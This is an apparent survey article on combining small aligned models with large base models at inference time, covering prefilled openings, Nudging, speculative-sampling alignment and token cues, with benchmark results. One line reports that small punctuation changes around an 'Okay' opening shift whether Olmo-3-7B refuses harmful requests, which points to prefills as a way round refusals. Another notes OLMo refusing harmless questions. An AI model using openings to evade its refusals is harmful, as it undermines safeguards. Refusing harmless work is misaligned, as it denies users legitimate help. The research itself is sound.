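One of the sample answers has a tidy layout that makes it look more reliable than it is. A user asked for a swimming workout of about 4,500 metres, including fifteen swims of 100 metres. Llama-3-70B with Pilot-3B produced a plan with stated totals of 1,000 metres for the warm-up, 3,000 for the main set and 500 for the cool-down. But the main set consists only of the fifteen swims, or 1,500 metres, and the listed warm-up and cool-down come to 1,300 metres each, so the real total is 4,100. The plan was still the best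 of the four shown for this prompt, since the other three methods' plans totalled between 2,500 and 3,300 metres.

Style could account for much of the gap between base and aligned models on such benchmarks. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score answers to open-ended prompts, and Llama-3-8B averaged 1.28 while its Instruct version averaged 7.62. The researchers used the stylistic disagreements that Lin and colleagues had found between base and aligned models to help decide which model should write each token.

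They also found that the Instruct version's answers were less varied than the base model's, with ten answers to the same prompt falling into fewer than three groups with different meanings, compared with about eight for the base model. An opening from an aligned model may also reduce variety, particularly if it is long enough to contain the first ideas, but Song and colleagues did not measure this.

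Two further tests would help show what the base model contributes. In the first, the small model would write the opening and finish the answer under the same length limits, so that the only difference is which model writes the continuation. In the second, judges would rate only the text after the hand-over point, a control that PreTTY also lacked.

### Later methods that pass a response between models

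The best later evidence on what an opening written by another model contributes comes from reasoning models. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model reason about a problem, cut the reasoning into ten pieces, and gave another model the first piece, then the first two, and so on. In one pair, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B started and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama finished.

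The second model attempted problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When it had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only once the borrowed text had stated the solution, so it was mostly copying. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.

A partial solution can therefore help another model find the rest, although the second model could have solved some of these problems alone. Weak-to-Strong Decoding resembles the second condition, because the base model continues freely. But all the models in this study had been trained to reason, and the first model was always better at the task. Qwen3-4B solved 70.0% of the AIME problems by itself and the larger Llama-based model solved 36.7%, so, as with Pilot-3B, the larger model was not the better one. Given the full reasoning, the second models scored within 0.2 points of the first on average.

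*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) describes a test in which an unchanged model finished solutions to 107 maths problems that different versions of it had started. Accuracy was highest when a version trained on its own answers had written the beginning. Part of this advantage may come from length, since the gain was concentrated on questions where the untrained version had written shorter beginnings.

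Other papers split the writing between the two models differently. In *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026), the small model writes all the reasoning and the large one gives only a short answer. In *RelayLLM* (2026), the small model still writes most of the response and calls the large one for a set number of tokens when it needs help.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, combined three models of the same size: a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a fully aligned version. The aligned model always writes the first and last 50 tokens. In between, a fourth model chooses which of the three writes each block of 50 tokens. With a chooser trained for each task, the system solved 59.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56.8% for the aligned model alone. Assigning the blocks at random lowered accuracy to 44.7%, so the choice of model still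 mattered after an aligned opening. On Alpaca, their test of instruction-following, the aligned model alone beat every combination, much as Pilot-3B did on AlpacaEval 2.

The method with the strongest theoretical guarantee keeps the small model involved throughout. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, start from speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. They use two versions of the small model, m₀ from before preference training and m₊ from after it. The trained version proposes a token y, and the method accepts it with probability

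$$\min\left(1, \frac{B(y \mid x, h)}{m_0(y \mid x, h)}\right)$$

where h is the response so far. Since m₊ does the proposing, this favours tokens in proportion to B · m₊/m₀. In other words, the large model's probabilities change by the same factor by which preference training changed the small model's. A corrected draw after each rejection takes care of the cases where the ratio exceeds 1. Li and colleagues prove that the result is exactly what preference training would ideally produce in the large model, provided that it did so in the small one.

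In experiments, a half-billion-parameter model raised the average reward of Llama-3-8B's responses from 5.63 to 6.14. Choosing the best of ten responses reached 6.37 but took 58 seconds per response instead of 11. The results for two older models, OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, are less reliable. Ordinary speculative sampling should leave a large model's average reward unchanged, yet it lowered OPT-6.7B's from 3.21 to 2.00 and raised OPT-13B's from 3.13 to 3.85. The new method brought the two models to 3.88 and 4.06, but these improvements are about as large as the unexplained changes. The comparison also omits the small model's own reward, so it is unclear whether the large model improved on it.

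## Adding guiding tokens later in the response

The effect of a prefilled opening can fade during the response, as PICA's often did when the user asked for a list. Nudging, which Fei and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, has a small aligned model supply tokens whenever the base model becomes uncertain. In their main tests, large base models performed nearly as well as their fine-tuned versions with this method, although the small model wrote only about a tenth of the text. The method works less well where post-training has added skills as well as style.

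### Where the base model needs help

Fei and colleagues needed a signal that does not require the target model, so they used the probability of the base model's most likely next token.

To test this signal, they had the aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B answer 200 questions from each of three datasets: GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions) and just-eval-instruct (open-ended requests). They used Lin and colleagues' rank method to mark every position where the base model ranked the aligned model's top token fourth or lower.

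The base models were usually uncertain at these positions. Their most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, compared with only 11% of all positions. When Llama-2-70B's top probability on GSM8K was under 0.1, its most likely token differed from the chat model's more than 90% of the time.

By Lin and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B, a 300-token response would have about 23 marked positions. The threshold would flag 33 positions, including about 19 marked ones and 14 false alarms, and would miss four or five of the marked ones. A false alarm does little harm if the small model writes a sensible word there, but a wrong number can ruin a calculation.

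A rule that intervenes only when the base model is uncertain misses places where the model is confident but wrong, as Llama-2-7B often was at the start of translations in Zhan and colleagues' work. BACo, Wang and colleagues' method for combining a base model with its aligned version, avoids this problem for the first token by always having the aligned model write it.

The small model must also write roughly what the large aligned model would have written. At the marked positions, the large model's first choice was among the small model's top three 58–88% of the time for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, depending on the dataset, but only 38–47% for OLMo. These figures somewhat overstate the match, since Nudging inserts only the small model's first choice.

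### The procedure

With a threshold γ, Nudging looks for the first position at which the base model's top probability is too low:

$$i = \min\{\, t : \max_w B(w \mid x, h_t) < \gamma \,\}$$

Here w ranges over the vocabulary and hₜ is the response before position t. Unlike Weak-to-Strong Decoding, which switches models once, this rule can use the small model any number of times.

1. The base model writes until it reaches position i. The method keeps everything before that position.
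2. The small model receives the question and the response so far, in its own chat format, and writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the small model ends its response within those tokens, the method adds all of them and stops.
4. Otherwise, the method keeps only the first word, meaning everything up to the first space, and the base model resumes from there.

Fei and colleagues insert whole words because the base model can turn a single token into the wrong word. On GSM8K, the Llama-2 chat model mostly started with the token "Sure", which the base model would complete as "Surely", and this usually led to worse answers. Inserting the whole word "Sure," with its comma prevents this. Using whole words also makes it possible to combine models that split text into different tokens.

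The stopping rule lets the base model end its turn, which an opening cannot do. But the rule works only if the base model is uncertain once the answer is complete. If it confidently starts a new question instead, the method doesn't call the small model.

Loops are a similar problem. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a base model stuck in a loop becomes more certain. Nudging therefore discards a stretch of base-model text if it is longer than 16 tokens and already appears in the response. It stops if the small model supplies the same word three times in a row or the response reaches 512 tokens.

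### A basketball problem

In the paper's example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a school basketball team and 26 of them get called back. The question is how many were not called back, and the answer is 39 + 4 − 26 = 17. Llama-2-70B on its own answers 21 without first showing any working.

When Llama-2-13B-Chat is the small model, it supplies "Sure," and then "I'd" at the start of the response, where the base model is uncertain. The base model continues with "love to help you with that." On its own, it would have continued with "I'm not sure I understand", but its top probability falls below the threshold again, so the chat model adds "So," and "let's" instead. The base model then works through the problem and reaches 17.

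With only "Sure, I'd" as a fixed opening, the base model would probably have given a polite response that missed the point. The second pair of words leads to the step-by-step solution. But this is one chosen example, and Fei and colleagues don't report a version of Nudging that adds guiding tokens only at the start.

### Results in three model families

The main test covered eleven benchmarks in maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. Every model received a plain instruction with no worked examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

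| Model | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 33.8 (70B) | 12.4 (27B) | 28.9 (7B) |
| Small aligned model alone | 42.5 (7B) | 55.7 (2B) | 31.3 (1B) |
| Large base model, nudged | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Target (large aligned model) | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

In each family, the two models together scored higher than either did alone, which Pilot-3B's openings did not achieve in chat. The large base model was therefore contributing something the small model lacked. The gain is clearest on puzzles that involve joining the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27B alone solved 6.7% of these and its 2B helper alone solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%.

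The narrow leads over the Llama-2 and OLMo targets each depend on one dataset. For Llama-2, it is Coin Flip, which describes people who flip or don't flip a coin and asks whether the coin is still heads up. The large aligned models tend to reply that the chance is 50%, so Llama-2-70B-Chat scores 38.3, while the nudged model scores 57.4. Without this dataset, the chat model would lead by 58.6 to 57.9, and Gemma-2's shortfall would grow from about 4 points to nearly 8. OLMo's lead comes from a set of arithmetic problems on which the nudged model scores 71.1 and the target 32.8.

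The base models' scores without nudging also understate what they can do. Fei and colleagues graded maths answers by taking the last number in the response, so a base model that solved the problem and then went on to invent another problem would probably be marked wrong. Some of the gain in maths may therefore come from the model stopping once it has answered. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems alone and 74.6% with nudging, but 82.56% without a helper when Song and colleagues gave it four worked examples.

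On open-ended requests, GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the fine-tuned ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

### Mixing model families

The small model doesn't have to come from the same family as the base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 25.5% of GSM8K problems alone, but when it nudged Gemma-2-27B, the pair solved 65.3%. Llama-2-70B-Chat, the largest aligned model in the Llama-2 family, solved 48.5%. On MMLU, the pair scored 67.0, compared with 57.4 for Llama-2-70B-Chat.

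The choice of helper mattered much more for maths than for general knowledge. With the aligned version of OLMo-7B, a weaker helper, Gemma-2-27B scored 43.3% on GSM8K and 64.4 on MMLU. With Gemma's own 2B helper, it scored 74.6% and 66.8.

Within the Gemma-2 family, a larger base model improved results substantially on the three benchmarks tested, but a larger helper improved them little. This fits the idea that the helper mainly supplies format, although the cross-family results show that not every small aligned model works well as a helper.

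### How much the small model writes, and what it costs

In most cases, about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. On just-eval-instruct, the share was 5.5% for Gemma-2, 15.7% for Llama-2 and 17.9% for OLMo. Most of the insertions were formatting marks or connecting words such as "Here". Ten percent of a 300-token response is 30 tokens, many more than the two in most of PreTTY's openings.

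When both models kept their intermediate results in memory, Llama-2-70B with its 7B helper ran at 0.87 times the speed of Llama-2-70B alone, so each response took about 15% longer. The user also needs memory for a second model. A simpler version, which calls both models through an API, has the base model write 16 tokens at a time and throws away whatever follows an uncertain position. On just-eval-instruct, this discarded 47.5% to 76.0% of the tokens the base model generated.

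Fei and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. Results changed little between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Comparison with ensembling, proxy tuning and worked examples

Ensembling averages the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. Proxy tuning shifts the large model's probabilities by the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions. The table gives average accuracy on the eleven benchmarks, with up to 200 questions from each.

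| Method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |

Nudging had the highest average score in every model family, but not on every task. With Gemma-2, proxy tuning scored slightly higher on all three maths datasets. Nudging's lead over ensembling in that family was 5 points, but it would be about 2 without the last-letter puzzle.

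The rival methods also ran in reduced forms. Ensembling used only each model's five most probable tokens, and proxy tuning used only tokens in the top 100 of all three models it needs. On 100 GSM8K problems, Nudging took 286 seconds, ensembling 3,026 and proxy tuning 5,330. All three methods ran through an API without caching, so these times mostly depend on the number of API calls. The gap could be much smaller in an efficient implementation.

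The comparison with in-context alignment used Lin and colleagues' prompt, which shows the base model three examples of good chat answers. With this prompt, Llama-2 averaged 46.6 on the eleven benchmarks, Gemma-2 averaged 59.8 and OLMo averaged 16.2, all well below their averages with Nudging. OLMo treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused them when given the prompt. For both Llama-2 and Gemma-2, however, the prompt beat Nudging on MMLU and a set of science questions.

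On open-ended requests, which the examples were written for, the two approaches scored almost the same. The prompt scored 4.39 out of 5 against Nudging's 4.24 for Llama-2, 4.45 against 4.41 for Gemma-2, and 3.25 against 3.28 for OLMo. If a user's requests are all of one kind, worked examples of that kind are therefore worth trying first.

### Complex instructions and newer models

Nudging can make a response worse when the instruction is unusual. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Without nudging, Gemma-2-27B partly followed the instruction, producing "a young, youthful, and yippee person" before it fell into repetition. With nudging, the inserted word "You" did start with Y, but it led the base model to copy the first line of the prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", as its response. OLMo's base model was uncertain at every token, so its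 small helper model wrote the whole response, which also failed to follow the instruction.

The Llama-3 results show a more general limit, which is that nudging a large base model can do worse than using the small aligned model alone. Meta's post-training for this family deliberately strengthened maths, coding and reasoning. As a result, the 8B aligned model solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems by itself, more than the 70B base model solved either alone (39.7%) or with nudging (68.5%). On the science questions, nudging lowered the base model's score from 89.6 to 84.3. On MMLU, the combination still scored slightly higher than the small model alone, at 66.2 against 64.9.

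Gan and colleagues tested Nudging on later Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with helpers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and base models of 8 to 9 billion. On the full GSM8K test set, Gemma-2-9B solved 59% of problems with a Llama helper and 50% with a Qwen helper. Llama-3.1-8B solved 29% with the Qwen helper. The trained versions of the two base models solved about 86% of a sample of 100 problems.

Pairs in which the helper wrote more than about 20% of the tokens tended to score worse. Gan and colleagues explain that a bad insertion makes the base model more uncertain, which leads to more insertions. They recommend measuring the insertion rate on a small sample to detect poor pairs early. Their own method blends the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions, but it improved scores little or not at all on the full test sets.

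Nudging did better in *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which used it to combine three general-purpose models of similar size. The combination averaged 0.625 across six kinds of task, compared with 0.582 for the best single model. With three specialised models, Nudging gained almost nothing (0.550 against 0.549). *MoCo* did not test whether a small aligned model can align a large base model. It shares an author with the Nudging paper.

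For reasoning, uncertainty at single tokens may be the wrong signal for deciding when to add guiding tokens. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) has a weaker model write most of the solution with help from a stronger one. Uncertainty at individual tokens predicted a wrong final answer barely better than chance, while the trend in confidence over the whole response predicted it much better. This is consistent with Fei and colleagues' analysis, because uncertainty at a token can indicate where two models would phrase things differently without indicating whether the solution is right.

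### What later insertions add to an opening

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of early and later help in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They steered two small base models with a trained value model, which scores the likely next tokens by how good a response they should lead to. In one version, the value model acted only on the first tokens of a response. In another, it acted wherever the base model's entropy was high, meaning that the probability was spread widely over the whole vocabulary. Steering by position was only partly effective, while entropy was the most reliable guide. Good results typically required steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, more than in Nudging.

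Gan and colleagues' attempt to limit insertions supports the same conclusion. They stopped the helper from adding tokens once its share passed 15%, so the base model had to finish alone. Accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell by 2 to 9 points. Each drop is small for a sample of this size, but accuracy fell in all four pairs.

A reward model, instead of an aligned model, can choose the tokens inserted later. Lin and Zhang (2026) do this in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also inserting tokens where entropy is high. They tested the method on instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear how well it would work on a base model.

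### Signs that an opening has worn off

The sample outputs in Fei and colleagues' paper show what a base model does when it no longer follows the format of an answer:

- It invents a new question. One nudged OLMo response correctly answered "English alphabet" and then asked and answered a question about how many letters that has.
- It repeats itself. A nudged Llama-2 response about two gods listed ten things they have in common, reached its conclusion, and then went through the same list again until it hit the length limit.
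- It answers twice. Another nudged Llama-2 response chose the right chemical and then started its reasoning again from the beginning.
- It drifts into a different kind of document. Without nudging, Gemma-2-27B followed its answer to a coin puzzle with a date and a list of video answers, as if it were copying a homework website.

Three of these four come from nudged responses, so later insertions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The user can count such failures automatically by searching for labels such as "Question:", repeated passages and responses that reach the length limit. A low probability for the most likely token after the hand-over point is another warning sign, but it won't reveal loops.

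The best remedy depends on how the response fails. If only the text after a complete answer is bad, a rule that cuts the response at the next "Question:" may be enough. If the response goes wrong at each new step or list item, inserting guiding tokens there, as Nudging does, is worth trying. If the response keeps its format but the reasoning is wrong, more formatting words are unlikely to help, and the user needs a more capable model.

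## Finding one fixed opening without a second model

A user without an aligned model can search for a fixed opening using only the base model. Wang and colleagues look for a token cue, which is one or two tokens that start every response. With a good cue, two base models solved about as many problems on several maths benchmarks as versions trained with reinforcement learning. They matched those versions less reliably on harder problems, and for some models the search found no useful cue.

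### Earlier work on the first tokens

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, chose the first token separately for each question. They took the model's ten most probable first tokens, continued greedily from each, and used the model's confidence in its final answer to choose among the ten responses. Mistral-7B solved 25.1% of GSM8K problems this way, up from 9.9% with greedy decoding. The greedy response often stated an answer immediately, while some of the others worked through the problem. However, the method has to generate ten responses for every question.

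In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly on the first eight tokens of its own solutions, without checking whether the solutions were right. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 38.3%. Training on full, checked solutions gave 38.5%, but required sampling 36.9 million tokens instead of 0.2 million. The title slightly overstates the result, because one in ten training examples was a full solution, and accuracy was highest at about that share.

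### How the search works

Wang and colleagues tried to recognise a good opening without knowing the right answers, by checking how often a model's answers to the same problem agreed. A model that works a problem out should reach the same answer most times, while guesses should vary.

1. Take 30 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Use beam search, which extends the most probable openings one token at a time, to find the 20 openings of up to two tokens with the highest average probability.
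2. For each opening and each problem, sample 16 continuations and extract their final answers.
3. Discard an opening if its share of responses without a final answer is more than 10 percentage points above the share with no cue.
4. For each remaining opening, compute the entropy of the answers to each problem, and choose the opening with the lowest average.

If a share p̂(a) of the 16 responses gives the answer a, the entropy in bits is

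$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\, \log_2 \hat p(a)$$

It is 0 if all the answers agree and 4 if all 16 differ. Here is an invented example with two openings and two problems.

| Opening | Answers to problem 1 | Answers to problem 2 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 responses give 17, 4 give 21 (0.81 bits) | all 16 give 5 (0 bits) | 0.41 bits |
| B | four different answers, 4 responses each (2 bits) | 8 give 5, 8 give 9 (1 bit) | 1.5 bits |

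The search would choose A, even if 17 and 5 were both wrong. An opening that never led to an answer would also get 0 bits, because the method counts a missing answer as one more kind of answer. The third step is meant to remove such openings.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a single token made up of a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence lacks one, and the base model tends to finish the sentence before it starts its response. The average entropy was 0.44 bits with this cue and 1.46 bits without it.

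To check the choice, Wang and colleagues tried 500 two-token openings on MATH-500. The chosen cue ranked eighth with 77.3% accuracy, and the best opening reached 78.4%. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, however. The word "Problem" on a new line had the fifth-lowest entropy of the 20 candidates, at 0.80 bits, but an accuracy of only 6.3%.

The search can also miss good openings that the base model rarely writes. "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%, but on average it was only the 542nd most probable first token. For SmolLM3-3B, another open base model, the search chose a blank line and "The", which raised accuracy on the HumanEval coding tasks from 17.2% to 21.8%. "Okay", which starts most of the reasoning examples in that model's training data, would have raised it to 45.8%. Adding candidates by hand can therefore help when the user knows what the training data look like.

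Testing 20 openings on 30 problems, with 16 continuations for each pair, takes 9,600 responses. The user does this once for each model and prompt format, and afterwards only has to add two tokens to each response.

### Results in maths and code

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo model trained with reinforcement learning (RL), while Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen one themselves. Both started from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen cue is "Alright" followed by a comma.

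| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, cue | Olmo-3-7B, after RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue | Qwen3-14B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

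The cue matched RL on all four maths benchmarks on Qwen, but on Olmo the trained model stayed ahead on both competition benchmarks. The trained Olmo model scored oddly low on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems should be easier than those in MATH-500. It may be losing marks for something other than its maths, such as how it presents the answer, so the cue's large lead there probably means little.

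The maths cue lowered Qwen's coding score by about four points. Under a second prompt format, the search chose a different cue for the same model. This cue, a blank line followed by "To", raised the coding score from 83.1% to 87.4%. A cue chosen on maths problems therefore needs testing on any other kind of task before it is used there.

Most of the improvement on MATH-500 comes from solving the same problems more reliably. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of the problems at least once without the cue and 95.4% with it. On AIME 2024, the cue also helped Qwen3-14B solve problems it had missed in 16 attempts without it, raising the share solved at least once from 37.9% to 61.5%.

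The cue also helped when the prompt already contained worked examples, which the PreTTY experiments did not test. With four examples in the prompt, the cue raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.8% to 67.5% for Olmo-3-7B and from 52.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3-14B, but it did not improve accuracy for SmolLM3-3B.

Wang and colleagues also compared their cues with openings from GEPA, which uses an outside language model to rewrite a text repeatedly based on graded results. GEPA had access to the correct answers. For Olmo, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500, about 11 points below the cue. They ran GEPA only once per model, so a better run might narrow the gap.

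All these comparisons are with models that had only one kind of further training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which went through the developers' full post-training, scored 92.1% on MATH-500 with no cue, and the reasoning version scored 96.5%. A prefilled base model would still score 14 to 19 points lower than these two.

### Response length

The cue lengthened Olmo's average response to MATH-500 problems from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, and a longer response lets a model do more reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning models reasoned at greater length on GSM8K when the first token was forced to be "Okay" or "Alright" than when it was forced to be "To" or "First".

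Length alone does not explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues tried ten random openings, and all produced longer responses than no cue did, but their accuracies ranged from 27.0% to 47.1%. A blank line followed by "marginBottom", a term from web design, produced responses averaging 11,540 tokens, with an accuracy of 33.3%.

They also cut all responses off at the same length, and the cued responses were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Finally, they let the base model answer several times without a cue and took the most common answer. Olmo-3-7B needed nine responses and 6.7 times as many tokens to match one cued response. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens.

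### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning can change both how a response begins and how it continues, while a cue replaces only the opening. If a cue recovers most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, the training probably worked mainly by making good openings more likely.

The per-token measurements fit this explanation. The early peak in KL divergence between the base and trained models also appears on text that the base model generated. Training made the cue more likely in Qwen3-14B as well as in Olmo-3-7B, raising its probability from 0.04 to 0.58.

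A more direct test is to let one model write the opening and the other continue from there. Wang and colleagues did this with Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500. The opening was everything up to the first blank line plus the next two tokens, which were "Okay" and a comma in 99% of the trained model's responses.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% | 4,625 tokens |
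| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% | 8,380 tokens |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% | 9,408 tokens |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% | 6,831 tokens |

This is the hybrid distribution from the chain-rule result, with a newly sampled opening for each response. The base model performed as well as the trained model when it continued from the trained model's opening, while the trained model performed almost no better than the base model when it continued from the base model's opening. On this benchmark, nearly all of the improvement from training came from the opening.

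The hybrid's responses were still about 27% shorter than the trained model's, though the two were about equally accurate. The two models therefore continued differently, and the hybrid matched the trained model's score more closely than its distribution of responses.

The trained model also depended on the prompt format used in training. With a different format, it scored only 52.8%, and the cue brought it back up to 77.5%. A user who changes the prompt may therefore need a cue even with a trained model.

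Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with the cue already in place. Before any training, Olmo-3-7B with the cue performed about as well as it did after 100 steps of ordinary training, and Qwen3-14B about as well as after 50. Further training with the cue added little. But the runs were small, with 300 steps on 7,500 problems and responses of at most 4,096 tokens, so longer training might have taught the models something that a fixed opening can't provide.

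### Harder problems and stronger training

A follow-up on harder problems found a smaller effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% and its trained version 19.3%. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a gain about 35% as large as the one from training.

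They then ran both models together and used the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%. Every response still began with "Alright", so the extra 5.2 points came from later tokens. Using the base model's top token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. As with Nudging, a few later tokens made a large difference, but this method has to run the trained model at every step.

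A base model seems to need more borrowed tokens to match a model with stronger training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The base model solved about 8% of AIME 2024 problems. It had to borrow 38 tokens per response to match the weaker trained version, at about 25%, and 280 to match the stronger one, at about 44%. Accuracy rose steadily as the base model borrowed more tokens, with no sudden jump after the opening.

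The same team found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's predictions throughout the response, much more than reinforcement learning did. The evidence for token cues may therefore not apply to models trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short training run and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. According to the paper, longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which the ProRL study argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even after extensive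 sampling. A cue would help little with such problems.

### Why an arbitrary word can become a cue

In the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, 83% of the model-generated worked solutions start with "Okay", although the word contains no instruction to reason.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this association causes the effect by editing the data and repeating part of the mid-training from the same checkpoint. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with each word placed after a full stop and a blank line.

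| Opening | Original data | "Okay" renamed "Chicken" | Renamed, and "Okay" used for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the model typically continued with ", let's see" and solved the given problem. It still treated chicken as a bird or a food in ordinary sentences. All the scores are low because these models were trained on only a tenth of the usual mid-training data. With the full amount, "Chicken" reached 76.9% and "Okay" 75.1%.

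"Okay" kept working after the renaming, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining. It stopped working once the model had seen the word introduce short questions, and the model then followed "Okay" with a new question. This is good evidence for the mixture account, in which an opening works by indicating what kind of document follows.

However, accuracy with no cue also rose after the renaming, from 13.8% to 23.3%, so part of the improvement with "Chicken" may be unrelated to the cue. A word can work without being a common opening in the worked solutions. "Hmm" started only 13 of about 149,000 solutions, but it produced 30.4% accuracy with the original data. The model may have learned the association elsewhere, or it may treat "Hmm" much like "Okay".

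The same kind of edit also changed the effect of an instruction in the prompt. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" scored 16.5% on MATH-500, up from 6.4%. "Think step by step" scored 14.9%. Some apparent instruction-following may therefore also be an association between the instruction's words and a kind of text.

The model's internal states changed in line with its accuracy. At regular points in each response, Wang and colleagues compared the internal state at one layer with about 48,000 states from training documents and found the ten most similar. In responses that began with "Chicken", the share of these matches that came from worked solutions rose from 36% with the original data to 79% after the renaming. Responses that began with "Okay" also had a share of 79% with the original data.

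These similarities are only correlations, and they don't guarantee good reasoning. The "Problem" opening moved the model's states towards documents about how to approach problems, but in one example the response restated the question and listed the steps without ever calculating the answer.

### Why the cue has to come early

Wang and colleagues also inserted "Okay" at the start of later paragraphs. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 69–71% with the cue in the first or second paragraph, compared with 38% for no cue in this test. With the cue in the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy fell to 23–30%, which was worse than using no cue.

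The model's internal states became more similar to those for worked solutions wherever the word appeared. After an early insertion, the similarity was still higher 128 tokens later, but after a late one, the increase soon faded. By the third paragraph, the earlier text has probably established what kind of document the model is writing, and one word is too little to change that.

Repeating the cue later is therefore not a substitute for Nudging, which inserts words that a model generates from the response so far. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues tried inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules, but none of the rules reproduced the benefit of the trained model's later tokens.

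### Models and prompts without a good cue

A cue that works for one model can lower another's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, scored 63.3% on MATH-500 without a cue, 65.7% with the cue the search selected for it, and 60.0% with Olmo's cue.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the search failed. Without a cue, 94% of the model's responses had no recognisable answer. No opening could raise that rate by more than 10 points, so the filter had no effect, and the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried scored above 2.0%. With worked examples in the prompt, the model reached 18.7%, and every cue they tested lowered that score. Before running the search, a user should therefore check how often the base model gives a recognisable answer.

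Changing the prompt format can improve accuracy as much as adding a cue. Under the prompt format used for Olmo, Qwen3-14B scored 55.3% on MATH-500 without a cue and 71.6% with the best cue the search found. Switching to the other format, with no cue, gave 72.2%. It therefore makes sense to try a few prompts first and then search for a cue under the best one.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. On open-ended factual questions, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that a generic opening did not help, since it gives no information about the answer. For harmful requests, a small change in the spacing and punctuation around "Okay" greatly affected whether Olmo-3-7B refused.

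## Refusal openings and safety

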